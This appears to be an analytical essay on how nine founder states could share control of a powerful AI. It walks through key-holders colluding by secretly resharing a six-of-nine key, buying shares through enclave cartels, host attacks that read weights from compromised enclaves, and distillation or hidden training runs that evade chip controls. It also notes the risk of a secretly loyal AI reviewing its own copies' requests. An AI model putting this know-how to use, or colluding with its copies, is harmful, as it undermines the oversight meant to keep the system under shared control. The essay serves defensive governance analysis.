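Busy founders will probably ask an AI to read the requests for them. If six of the nine founders follow advice from the same model, whoever controls that model can pass any request, and so could anyone to whom it is secretly loyal. The problem is worse if the model is the shared AI itself, because it would be reviewing requests from its own copies. Schrock's draft forbids anyone to approve an action they initiated, but the machine compares only registered people and keys, so an official who presses "approve" whenever the AI recommends it would pass that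 check.

The founders could use models from different suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty or flaw would be less likely to affect six votes. They could also vote less often, on standing rules that software enforces. A rule might let agents use up to a set amount of computing power on approved kinds of work, and require the founders' approval for anything larger. An agent could get around a limit on individual requests by splitting a large job into many small ones, so the rule should also limit the weekly total.

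## What stops k key-holders from acting together in secret?

Key-holders can also knowingly approve something harmful. If six of the nine founders in Forethought's plan want to take the AI from the other three, the key will work for them, because any six founders can use it, whether or not they held a vote or told the other three.

With plain secret sharing, the six can pool their shares at a private meeting and rebuild the key without leaving a trace. They also have the encrypted weights, since each founder keeps either a full copy or a fragment, and six fragments are enough to rebuild the copy. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) note in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that whoever divided the secret can't detect this collusion without access to the holders' private messages, let alone prove it to a judge. Companies that split a customer's signing key among several servers have the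 same problem. According to *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, nothing stops enough of those servers from signing transactions the customer never requested, or from rebuilding the key.

Colluders who distrust one another can use multi-party computation to let all six learn the key without seeing one another's shares. No colluder then has a copy of another's share that could later serve as evidence.

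### Six votes to end the six-vote rule

The same six founders could change the rule for good. Resharing, which moves a key to new holders without rebuilding it, works for any group that meets the current threshold:

1. The six choose a committee of three officials, any two of whom will be able to use the key.
2. They reshare the key to the committee by the method described earlier.
3. Four of the six founders erase their old shares. Only five old shares then remain, one too few to open anything.

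The public key stays the same, so the other founders' software would not detect any change. Two officials would then control the AI, while three governments would still believe that it needs six approvals.

A yearly test of every share would expose the last step, because four founders could no longer show a working share. The six can avoid detection by erasing nothing. The old shares then pass every test, and the committee can open the file at any time.

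The six might hesitate, since two of the three officials could expel the third in the same way. But they could choose a rule that requires all six of them, and no smaller group could then change it. At the absence rate assumed earlier, a six-of-six key would fail 47 per cent of the time. Dividing each founder's share among several officials would reduce that rate.

A charter can require unanimous approval to change the threshold, but plain key shares can't enforce that rule, because any group that can use the key can also reshare it under a new threshold.

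### When nine shares have fewer than nine owners

The earlier estimate that a spy has a 0.00006 chance of getting six of nine shares assumed that each holder fails independently, with probability 0.1. If one party already controls three of the shares, it needs only three of the other six, and the chance of getting them is about 0.016, roughly 250 times higher.

| Shares one party already controls | Chance that it can get the rest of the six |
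|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00006 |
| 1 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.34 |

If one party controls three shares, the founders would have to raise the threshold to eight to bring the risk back down. Any two holders could then block every action.

Five of MacAskill's nine founders belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. If they acted as one party, the last row of the table would apply. This is a pessimistic case, since they may well disagree about AI, but it shows why the founders should consider alliances as well as the number of shares.

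Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, propose a way to measure this. A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) is a group whose rules run as code on a blockchain, and its members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. Austgen and colleagues group members who want the same result in every vote and count each group as a single voter. The version of the measure they use most depends only on the size of the largest group. By that measure, if five of nine founders always want the same result, voting power is as concentrated as in an organisation where one member holds 56 per cent of the votes. Austgen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe members' interests directly, though past votes give some indication.

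Two thefts show how a nominal threshold can depend on a single company or person. Ronin, a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity, required signatures from five of its nine validators, the computers that approve transfers. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. In November 2021, to cope with a rush of users, Sky Mavis also got permission to sign for a fifth, which belonged to the players' DAO. It stopped using the permission the next month, but nobody revoked it.

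On 23 March 2022, an attacker used all five keys to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of the digital dollar USDC, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*. Together these were worth roughly $600 million. The attacker had compromised one Sky Mavis employee, and the company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

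If the nine validators had been independent, the chance of losing five would have been about 0.0009 at the rate used above. Because five keys were available through one company, the chance was 0.1, the same as that of a break-in at the company. Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis planned to require eight of nine signatures and add more validators in response. A threshold of eight would force an attacker who had taken over Sky Mavis's four validators to compromise four of the other five, but it would also let Sky Mavis block any transfer by itself.

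Multichain, a service for moving digital money between blockchains, had told its users that it divided its keys among many computers. In July 2023, its team announced that Chinese police had taken away the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, on 21 May, and that the computers ran under his personal cloud account. Nobody else on the team could access the account. Before the announcement, somebody had moved more than $100 million of users' money to unknown addresses, and Multichain shut down.

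The owners of a shared AI should find out who could use each share in practice, including cloud providers, administrators and anyone whose old access was never revoked. If two founders store their shares with the same provider, that provider holds two shares.

### Buying the missing shares

A party with three shares might try to buy three more. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Hacking Distributed, 2018) gives three reasons why buying votes is hard in ordinary elections. Vote buying is usually a crime, a secret ballot stops the buyer from checking how the seller voted, and the seller has no guarantee that the buyer will pay.

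Trusted hardware can remove the last two obstacles. The seller runs voting software inside an enclave, and the enclave's attestation proves to the buyer that the software will vote as instructed but can't spend the seller's money. The buyer's enclave proves to the seller that it will pay. Hacking Distributed calls such a secret cartel a "Dark DAO". It can stay inactive until it has enough votes to win, so failed attempts can go unnoticed.

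A similar enclave could buy shares of a key from their holders. It would check each share against the values published for verifiable secret sharing, rebuild the key once it had six, and then pay the sellers. If too few holders responded, it would delete the shares it had collected. The sellers would never learn who else had taken part.

In 2018 this was only a design, and one obstacle was that Intel would have had to license the malicious software. Austgen and colleagues later built the first working prototypes, which buy votes in DAOs on Ethereum. They don't consider such cartels a current threat, because few DAOs are decentralised enough. A briber who needs only three of nine founders might not bother with a cartel either, but the enclave would still let the briber and the founders deal without trusting each other.

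The price of a vote depends on what the voter stands to lose. In Austgen and colleagues' model, the price is slightly more than twice the value the voter places on the outcome, because the voter gives up a gain and suffers an equal loss. If the AI were worth $1 trillion, one of MacAskill's smaller founders would own about $19 billion of it and should be expensive to bribe. However, the official who keeps that founder's key share may earn an ordinary salary and accept a much smaller bribe. Requiring several officials to act together to use each founder's key share makes a private bribe harder to arrange.

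Threats can work in the same way as bribes if the official can prove that they obeyed. Designers of electronic elections therefore try to give voters no receipt showing how they voted. Co-owners who want accountability need a receipt for each official's approval, and a signature works well as one. The co-owners can't easily hide approvals from someone making threats, but they can choose officials who live in different countries and let them report threats confidentially.

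A founder could rent out its vote while appearing to keep its share. Kelkar, Babel and colleagues explain in *Complete Knowledge* how an enclave or multi-party computation can let someone use a key under set conditions without knowing the key. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a wallet platform, described in *Liquefaction*, that uses this to break the usual assumption that an individual controls each private key. A founder that rented out its vote this way would still pass a yearly test that its share worked.

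Founders can ask for a stronger proof, in which the holder computes a huge number of hashes. An enclave or a joint computation could compute only a fraction of them, so the holder must know the share in readable form to do the rest. The first schemes needed so many hashes that their designers suggested old Bitcoin-mining machines. In *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026), the holder computes the hashes one after another, so far fewer are needed and ordinary hardware may be enough. The proof shows that the holder is free to use the share, but the holder could still have sold a copy.

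### Would the plotters trust one another?

Key-holders who conspire risk being cheated by one another. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, considered holders who want to learn a secret and prefer that as few others as possible learn it. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) gives the example of heirs who each hold a share of the location of a pot of gold.

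Suppose six such founders agree to reveal their shares at the same moment. If five of them do, the sixth can work out the key whether or not it reveals its own share, and by staying silent it becomes the only one who can. If fewer than five of the others reveal theirs, it learns nothing either way. Staying silent never leaves a founder worse off and sometimes helps, so every founder stays silent.

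Adding more rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody will reveal a share in the last round, so nobody has a reason to reveal one in the round before, and the argument runs back to the start. Halpern and Teague proved that any procedure with a known time limit fails in this way, and they solved the problem by making the end unpredictable. For three holders who must all take part, their protocol works roughly like this:

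1. Each holder secretly tosses a weighted coin that lands heads, say, 20 per cent of the time.
2. A joint calculation tells everyone whether the number of heads is odd, without showing whose coins landed heads.
3. If it is odd, each holder with heads reveals their share. Three heads give them the secret. Otherwise they start again with new shares.

A holder with heads doesn't know whether the other two also have heads. When the total number of heads is odd, the chance that they do is 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²), or about 6 per cent. A holder who stays silent therefore has a 6 per cent chance of being the only one to learn the secret. Otherwise, the other two notice that a share is missing and stop for good. A holder gains by cheating only if having the secret alone is worth more than 17 times as much as sharing it.

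The holders need 125 attempts on average, but computers could finish within minutes. Each attempt takes four rounds of messages in the version that *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) describes. Halpern and Teague's method requires messages to arrive on time, and they believe the problem has no solution if messages can take arbitrarily long.

Distrust is therefore a weak defence against collusion. The plotters could also send their shares to an enclave that gives the key to all six of them or to none. Founders acting lawfully avoid the problem in a similar way, because none of them gains anything by withholding its share from the enclave that runs the model.

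### Tracing shares that are for sale

In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan imagine a collector who advertises $100 for each share of a secret and promises sellers that nobody will be able to prove anything against them. With ordinary secret sharing, the promise holds because the dealer knows every share and could have fabricated the evidence.

They therefore give each holder a share in two parts. One part contains a secret that only the holder knows, which prevents the dealer from framing an innocent holder. The other depends on a secret that only the dealer knows and can use to identify a leak. The dealer also needs to see what the sellers handed over, which could happen if the collector is working undercover, resells the material or is arrested with it.

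The tracing method in Boneh, Partap and Rotem's *Traceable Secret Sharing* needs less evidence. Suppose holders 1 and 2 in the earlier three-of-five example sell a device that contains their shares and reveals the secret to anyone who adds a third. An investigator enters a made-up share for position 3, then raises its value by one. The change in the answer is the multiplier the device applies to that share. She repeats this for positions 4 and 5 and finds that the three multipliers are 1, 1/3 and 1/6.

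Dividing 1 by each of these gives 1, 3 and 6, which fit the curve (x − 1)(x − 2)/2. That curve is zero at x = 1 and x = 2, the positions of the two sellers. In the full scheme, the positions are long random numbers instead of 1 to 5, which makes each share twice as long.

Tracing works only while the sellers are too few to rebuild the key themselves. It could catch five founders looking for a sixth, but six working together could rebuild the key and sell that, which would reveal nothing about them. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan likewise call tracing "meaningless" once enough holders work together.

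*Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that it's easy to build devices that defeat the guarantees of all the earlier schemes. It presents stronger schemes, which also cover more complicated rules such as Forethought's two-part vote. Devices that remember earlier questions are harder still to trace, and *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for them.

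### Rewarding the plotter who informs

Dziembowski and colleagues deal with the harder case, in which enough holders have agreed to rebuild the secret. Their scheme makes the colluders compute an enormous number of hashes to recover it. Multi-party computation would be far too slow for this, so at least one colluder must do much of the work alone on an ordinary machine. The record of that work is proof that another holder colluded.

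The colluder can send the proof to a judge, which might be a program on a blockchain that confiscates the accused holder's deposit and gives part of it to the informer. Nobody can frame an honest holder, even if the dealer and all the other holders conspire.

The scheme has limits that matter for a shared AI:

- It fails if a single group whose members trust one another controls k shares, because none of them will inform. It would have done nothing about the five keys available through Sky Mavis.
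- Its guarantee of punishment assumes an honest dealer, whereas the founders would prefer to create their key without one.
- A proof is worthless once the holders have lawfully opened the secret, because anyone could then have obtained it properly. The founders would need a new key, and newly encrypted weights, after each approved opening.

The deposits would also have to be very large. If six founders seize an AI that nine own equally, each of their stakes rises from 1/9 to 1/6. For an AI worth $1 trillion, that is a gain of about $56 billion each. A smaller deposit wouldn't deter a founder, even one who was certain to lose it.

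Colluders can also discourage informing by each paying a deposit into a contract that destroys the money if anyone informs. In *Breaking Omertà*, Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) prove that no system of rewards can defeat such a contract if the deposits are large enough, even when informers are anonymous and can identify everyone involved.

However, the plotters have to risk much more money than the honest system requires. Kelkar and colleagues designed a system that resists collusion unless each plotter deposits more than about k − 1 times the official deposit, and showed that no system can do much better. With a threshold of six and an official deposit of $10 billion per founder, each plotter would have to put up about $50 billion, because an informer could win at most the deposits of the other five.

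Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) extended the original scheme to cover colluders who use a trusted third party, such as a contract of this kind, to rebuild the secret. In their version, honest holders also no longer have to compute hashes jointly. But the deterrent is still financial, and a government that expects the AI to decide a contest between great powers may be willing to lose its deposit.

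### Devices, delays and rivals

The founders could instead make it harder to combine shares in private. They could store each share in a tamper-resistant device like the ones that protect the internet's root key. A founder could use the device to help decrypt something but couldn't read the share inside. The device could also log every request and require nine signatures to reshare the key, which would finally enforce the charter's unanimity rule.

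A log helps only if the excluded founders can see it. The device could require proof that the request had appeared on a public blockchain, as Buterin suggested for AI chips. Six founders could still open the weights, but not secretly.

These protections work only until someone extracts the shares from the devices. Six officials probably couldn't do that, but six governments with good laboratories and plenty of time might. Backup copies would need the same protection, or the plotters could use those instead. The founders would also have to give up the proof that each holder knows its share, because the device is meant to keep the holder from knowing it.

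The devices could also wait a week before acting. Letting any four founders cancel during the delay, which earlier seemed a good defence against deception, would not stop six colluding founders, because only three others are left. Letting three cancel would in effect raise the threshold to seven. Without that power, the three would have to use the week in other ways, such as going to court, stopping deliveries of chip-making equipment or disabling their own chips.

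The founders can also impose a delay by encrypting the key so that recovering it takes a week of continuous computation. Dziembowski and colleagues point out that someone with faster hardware would finish sooner. The other founders would get no warning either, so this is a poor substitute for a device that announces each request.

Choosing key-holders who are rivals makes it harder to find six who will collude. If the nine holders formed three blocs of three, and each bloc had a 0.1 chance of joining a plot as a unit, the chance of at least two blocs joining, which would supply the six holders needed, would be 0.028. If the nine holders decided independently, each with the same 0.1 chance, the chance of at least six joining would be 0.00006. The founders could also give an outside institution, such as an international court, one part of a two-part lock so that six founders couldn't act without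 it.

An outsider with no stake in the AI may be impartial, but the earlier formula for bribes implies that it would also be cheap to bribe. A rival with a large stake would be more expensive to bribe, but would probably use its veto more often. The best outside key-holder might be an institution whose income and reputation depend on its independence, and whose staff have too much to lose from a scandal.

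### Proving where a stolen model came from

If six founders take the weights anyway, the others may want to prove that a model found elsewhere is the shared one. *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026) describes a way to hide a mark in a jointly trained model for this purpose. The mark is a long list of random numbers. During training, each participant adds a piece of the mark, which moves the weights slightly towards the list. If a suspect model's weights match the list much more closely than chance would explain, the model almost certainly came from the group. The test would wrongly flag an unmarked model about 3 times in 100,000.

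Bakr and colleagues divide the list by Shamir's method, so only k participants together can run the test, and they can do so without reassembling the list. The mark stayed detectable with up to 128 participants and lowered accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point at the recommended strength. It also survived when the researchers deleted 90 per cent of the weights or trained the model further on up to a fifth of the original data. Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the old one, removed the mark. All the experiments used small image classifiers.

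A six-of-nine mark would be useless to three founders if the other six took the model. Those six could rebuild the list and subtract the mark, while the excluded three couldn't run the test. If the threshold were three, the excluded founders could prove their case, but any three of the six could still erase the mark first.

Giving each of the nine founders a separate mark would suit this dispute better, because the thieves wouldn't know the other three founders' lists. Bakr and colleagues found that separate marks weaken as the group grows, and they could no longer detect them with 16 or more participants. With nine founders, the marks might still be strong enough to detect.

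But the six could remove them by distillation, since they would have the training data and the chips. The test also requires access to the suspect model's weights, which a government running the model in secret wouldn't provide. And because all nine founders helped make the model, proof of where it came from doesn't show who took it.

### Does exposure help?

Rival key-holders and tamper-resistant devices can stop a secret takeover as long as the key-holders stay rivals and nobody breaks into the devices. Tracing, informers and watermarks only expose a takeover, so they work by making plotters afraid of the consequences.

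Deterrence depends on the chance of exposure as well as the penalty. With equal shares and a threshold of six, if exposure is certain, seizure stops being worthwhile once the penalty destroys a third of the AI's value. If the chance of exposure is 50 per cent, the penalty must destroy two-thirds. If the chance is below one in three, even losing everything they took wouldn't deter the plotters, and the founders would need penalties that reach beyond the AI, such as trade sanctions or confiscated deposits.

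Exposure may also come late. Ronin's owners took six days to notice that money was missing, even though the ledger was public. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing.

How much the delay matters depends on what the plotters still need. If six founders have taken a model that runs on chips they already own, the others can refuse to supply new chips, cut off customers and persuade engineers to leave. These measures hurt most when the plotters still have to train better models or replace hardware, and less if the AI can already design chips, run factories or help them resist sanctions. The Nexperia dispute shows that a court can suspend a chief executive without regaining control of the business. A powerful AI could give its holders a lasting lead during such a dispute.

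Founders who rely on exposure should therefore agree in advance on what they would cut off and make sure any three of them could do it within days without waiting for a vote.

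## What can whoever controls the hardware do in spite of the keys?

A founder that hosts the AI controls the buildings, the power supply and the machines on which the unlocked weights run. It can therefore do a good deal without anyone else's key share, and may not need five accomplices.

| What the host could do | What a six-of-nine key does about it | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights out of its own chips | Prevents it only while the weights are locked | Watched machines and better chips |
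| Seize a data centre while an approved model is running | Nothing until the current permission expires | Short permissions and chips that need licences |
| Switch the AI off for the other founders | Nothing at that site, but six others can start the model elsewhere | Data centres in several countries |
| Train a new model and leave the old one locked | Nothing | Control over chips and their supply |

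### Reading the weights out of the chips

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone who can open a server can cheaply defeat an enclave, the sealed part of a chip to which the founders would release their key. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed an attack called Battering RAM, and a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published a similar one, WireTap. The devices for these attacks cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

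Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. In October the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers extended their work to DDR5, the current type. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that their equipment cost less than $1,000, mostly because they bought it second-hand, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attack also affects Nvidia's protection for AI chips because, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains, that protection relies on an enclave in the accompanying Intel or AMD processor.

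| Attack | Equipment | Access | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under 50 euros | Brief access to the motherboard | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 |
| WireTap | Up to $1,000 | Physical access | Intel servers with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5; Nvidia's protection for AI chips |

A host already has all of this access. It also wouldn't need to extract a terabyte of weights from a protected chip. Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that an Intel machine uses to certify its attestations, even though Intel's system rated the machine as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a statement that a program is running in an enclave when it isn't. The researchers also used an attestation from a chip in a different computer to pass Nvidia's check while running AI workloads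 with no protection. If the founders' servers accepted a forged statement, they would send their shares to an unprotected machine.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all keep the same master key in their enclaves. They obtained that key by breaking into one computer. The key to a shared AI's weights would be just as exposed, since every server that runs the model needs it.

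In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Schneier replied in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to guard against.

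The disagreement is partly about who the customer fears. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that AMD's design is meant to protect customers from a cloud company that operates the server's software, but relies on the same company not to tamper with the hardware. This makes sense for a bank that worries about a rogue administrator, but much less for founders who worry about the host itself.

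The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. That is only mildly reassuring, because the Leuven researchers say their attack leaves no trace. They say an attacker might get access through maintenance staff or government surveillance.

### A list of trusted machines

The natural remedy is a better chip, but that may be a long way off. The weakness is that server chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the encrypted data reveals patterns. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix this in existing processors with an update. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's older consumer chips resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued them partly because the stronger encryption was slow. He considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

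Sakurai proposes checking who runs a machine as well as what it is running. Every server processor has a unique identifier. An organisation signs a certificate for each processor in its guarded buildings, and a customer's software accepts an attestation only if the processor's identifier matches a certificate. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a similar system for Intel's chips.

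Sakurai's scheme stops an outsider from passing off a machine kept elsewhere as one in a data centre. It explicitly does not cover an attacker who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, as the host of a shared AI can. Bronk and colleagues already allow someone other than the owner to sign the certificates, so the founders could adapt the scheme by signing them after their own inspectors had examined each server and sealed the room. The host would then have to attack a listed machine in front of the inspectors' cameras, and couldn't take it to a laboratory to work on unhurried. Intel's software makes these certificates valid for five years by default, but the founders would probably want to renew them every few weeks.

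### Could a cloud provider take Claude's weights?

Anthropic already depends on hosts that compete with it. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Claude's weights were in ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and Microsoft had just announced that it would host Claude too. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, that company's espionage team would have virtually unlimited physical access and could extract the weights without much difficulty.

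He didn't think this was likely. He guessed there was a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic's stricter protections covered cloud partners without exception. He later pointed to a May 2025 change that removed sophisticated insiders from the standard. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario fell outside the policy's scope and doubted that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. Habryka objected that few readers would take "insiders" to include another company's staff. By his reading, Anthropic's definition could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed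 this, saying he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom worked at Anthropic.

Another commenter defended the providers' engineering. Amazon's Nitro System, which controls its cloud servers, gives no employee, however senior, a way to reach customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He also cited Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which sets out what a data centre would need to withstand physical attacks, and took it to mean that current data centres fall short.

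The enclave attacks of 2025 make Habryka's view of the engineering more plausible, though none of them targeted Nitro. The two sides were also describing different attackers. The commenter said Nitro resists individual operators who try to get round the controls. But Amazon designed Nitro, and a system that restrains every employee might not stop the company's management from deciding to build or install something else.

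Much of the protection therefore comes from the law and from the provider's reputation. One of Habryka's critics argued that a theft would be a felony and that Microsoft would lose far more by being caught than it could gain. This seems a good reason to expect large companies not to steal, but it is a weaker reason to expect the same of a government, which can change the law and doesn't risk a fall in its share price.

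### Seizing a site while the model runs

A host can also use the weights without removing them from the enclaves. If the US government took over a data centre where an approved model was running, the founders' key would already have unlocked the weights, and the model would keep answering questions until the permission expired.

How much the host gains depends on how long the permission has left. Suppose the site has 100,000 chips and each copy of the model needs eight, so 12,500 copies can run at once. If a copy does as much work in an hour as a person does, a permission with a week left gives the host 2.1 million hours of work, or about 1,000 years of one person working full-time. A permission with a day left gives it about 150 years. Both figures are probably too low, because one copy can usually handle many tasks at once.

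Short permissions also leave less time for a physical attack, but only if the enclave erases its key. Asad and colleagues note that the host's software can pause a protected program. A paused program can't answer questions or erase its key, so the host could freeze a server with the key still in memory and let its engineers work on it for months. To prevent this, the founders would need hardware that erases the key by itself, such as the sealed flexHEG enclosures described earlier.

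The kill switches in Forethought's proposal would have to work like operating licences, with chips needing permission to run, because a host can block an order to stop. In Finnveden's variant, each founder can destroy its own chips, but the host can block that order too if the chips are in its buildings, so a founder that wants to keep this threat should house its chips at home.

### Locks on nuclear weapons abroad

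Governments faced the problem of an untrusted host during the Cold War, when they stationed nuclear weapons in other countries. Between 1959 and 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles. British crews operated the missiles, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. A launch required a British officer and an American officer to turn separate keys, a two-of-two rule that let either government block it.

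The keys worked well against a reckless crew or a hurried order. They probably would not have stopped Britain if its government had decided to seize a site. The American officer's key operated a switch in equipment on a British base, and engineers with enough time can usually bypass a switch. The United States relied at least as much on the alliance and on its officers being there to raise the alarm.

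In late 1960, members of a US congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and saw that at some of them a lone American sentry guarded allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. In June 1962, President Kennedy's National Security Action Memorandum 160 ordered locks, known as permissive action links, for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. Sastry and colleagues compare their start switch to these locks.

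The locks were designed to hold only until American forces could recover or destroy the weapon. A host with good laboratories might eventually have defeated an early lock, or taken the weapon apart for its nuclear material. Later versions also disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes.

Delaying a thief is less useful for protecting an AI's weights than for protecting a warhead. Once a government recovers a stolen warhead, the thief no longer has it, but founders who recover a stolen server don't know how many copies of the weights the thief has made. A lock on weights therefore has to hold for as long as the model remains valuable.

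A lock also matters less when whoever controls the hardware already has an equivalent of their own. In the Thor case, Britain had tested its own atomic bomb in 1952, so it had little to gain from stealing an American one.

### Refusing service to the others

A founder with a key share can consent or refuse, but can't make a host keep the machines running. Asad and colleagues say that AMD's design doesn't try to guarantee service, because nobody can enforce it against an adversary who controls the power switch. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about AI models with enclaves, also leaves denial of service and physical attacks outside its scope.

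A host can also degrade the service without ending it. It could give the other founders' requests fewer chips and blame maintenance. This would be harder to prove than a shutdown, so the founders should measure the service themselves and agree in the charter on a minimum speed.

The main remedy is a second place to run the model, such as the half of the computing capacity that Forethought would put outside the United States. Besides those chips and six key shares, the other founders would need a recent copy of the weights, engineers who know how to run the system, and a power supply that the United States doesn't control.

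Every additional host is also another party that might extract the weights. If each host has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so during the project, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent with two hosts, 27 per cent with three and 61 per cent if all nine founders run the model. Founders who care about both secrecy and continued service might run the model in two or three countries. The others could keep encrypted copies and enough chips to take over if they had to.

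### Training a replacement

If a host keeps its chips, its engineers and the training data, the lock on the old weights protects the other founders only for the time it takes the host to train a model of the same quality.

That time is getting shorter. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose the original training run took three months on all of the project's chips. With half of the chips and the same methods, the United States would need six months to repeat it. After a year of progress at the slowest of these rates, it would need two months, and at the fastest, three days. It would also avoid repeating the project's failed experiments, because its engineers would remember what worked.

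A six-month delay may not deter anyone. By the earlier condition on seizure, a founder entitled to 52 per cent of the AI's value gains by going alone unless doing so destroys at least 48 per cent of that value. If the AI produces its value evenly over three years, a six-month delay loses only about 17 per cent. The real loss would be higher, since the host would have to pay for the run and might lose customers and suppliers. The other founders could also use the old model in the meantime, and in a close race a six-month lead might be decisive.

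The host can save more time through distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the shared AI using only that AI's answers. Ansari reports an argument by Pistillo and Villalobos that a developer could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and distil from it a product whose own training stays below a legal limit. In a shared project, the teacher would be the AI that all the founders paid for. According to the same analysis, further training typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, so a host could start from an openly published model and train it on the shared AI's answers.

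To prevent distillation, in which a founder trains its own model on the shared AI's answers, the founders could limit how many questions each one asks, watch for bulk collection of answers, and hide the AI's reasoning. These measures might work against a founder with a small share. But a founder entitled to half of the AI's work would legitimately receive an enormous number of answers, and the others couldn't easily tell whether it had saved them. The resulting model might be somewhat worse than the original, but it would run on any suitable chips without anyone's permission. Distillation can also remove a watermark.

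### Can the others still control the chips?

If neither the weights nor the answers can be protected, the founders' remaining safeguard is to control large training runs, which they would first have to detect. Ansari cites a calculation that the training run for BLOOM, an openly published language model, could have been disguised as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. By the same arithmetic, a run at the 10^27 limit in MacAskill's draft treaty could be disguised as 100 jobs of 10^25 operations each.

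Splitting a training run across sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. The sites training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models, but Barnett notes that leading AI companies were still publishing research on them in 2026.

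Honest founders could use the same methods to spread a training run over several countries, so that no host could finish it alone. However, each site normally holds a full copy of the weights during such a run, so more hosts would be able to steal them.

The best counterargument is that advanced AI chips are hard to get. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all of them, that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Forethought chose four founders for their place in the chip supply chain, including the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. These four could refuse to supply a host that broke the agreement.

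This threat would take years to have its full effect. If chips last three years and a host can't buy more, it loses about a third of its original chips each year. But if methods also improve threefold each year, the remaining chips can do twice the work of the original set after one year and three times the work after two. The host would still fall behind rivals that had both new chips and new methods, but it could train a replacement well before then.

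The founders also don't control the whole supply chain. The largest maker of advanced chips, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which isn't one of the nine founders. Barnett says most AI chips are in US data centres, so the United States, the founder the others most want to restrain, has the largest stock. An embargo could also lead the host to build its own chip industry, and Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire this way. Cutting off supply would therefore be a serious threat to a small founder that broke away, but a weak one to the United States in the first year or two, when the threat would matter most. To act faster, the founders would need chips that already required their licences.

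### Is it enough for tampering to leave traces?

The host would hold those chips, and no known device can resist a determined state forever. Ansari argues that the controls need only be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves marks an inspector can find. This is because a state with specialised laboratories could defeat the controls on one chip, but attacking thousands one at a time would be impractical. Ansari compares this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can't physically prevent a state from diverting nuclear material but tries to detect it in time for others to respond.

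Random inspection works well for controls that a host has to defeat on many chips. To run half of its 100,000 chips without a licence, the host would have to alter 50,000 of them, and inspectors who opened ten chips at random would find at least one altered chip 99.9 per cent of the time. But to steal the weights, the host might need to alter only one of its 12,500 servers, and inspectors who opened ten servers at random would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time.

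The International Atomic Energy Agency schedules inspections according to how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon, and it aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month. A host can copy the weights in a couple of minutes, so no inspection schedule is fast enough to prevent the loss.

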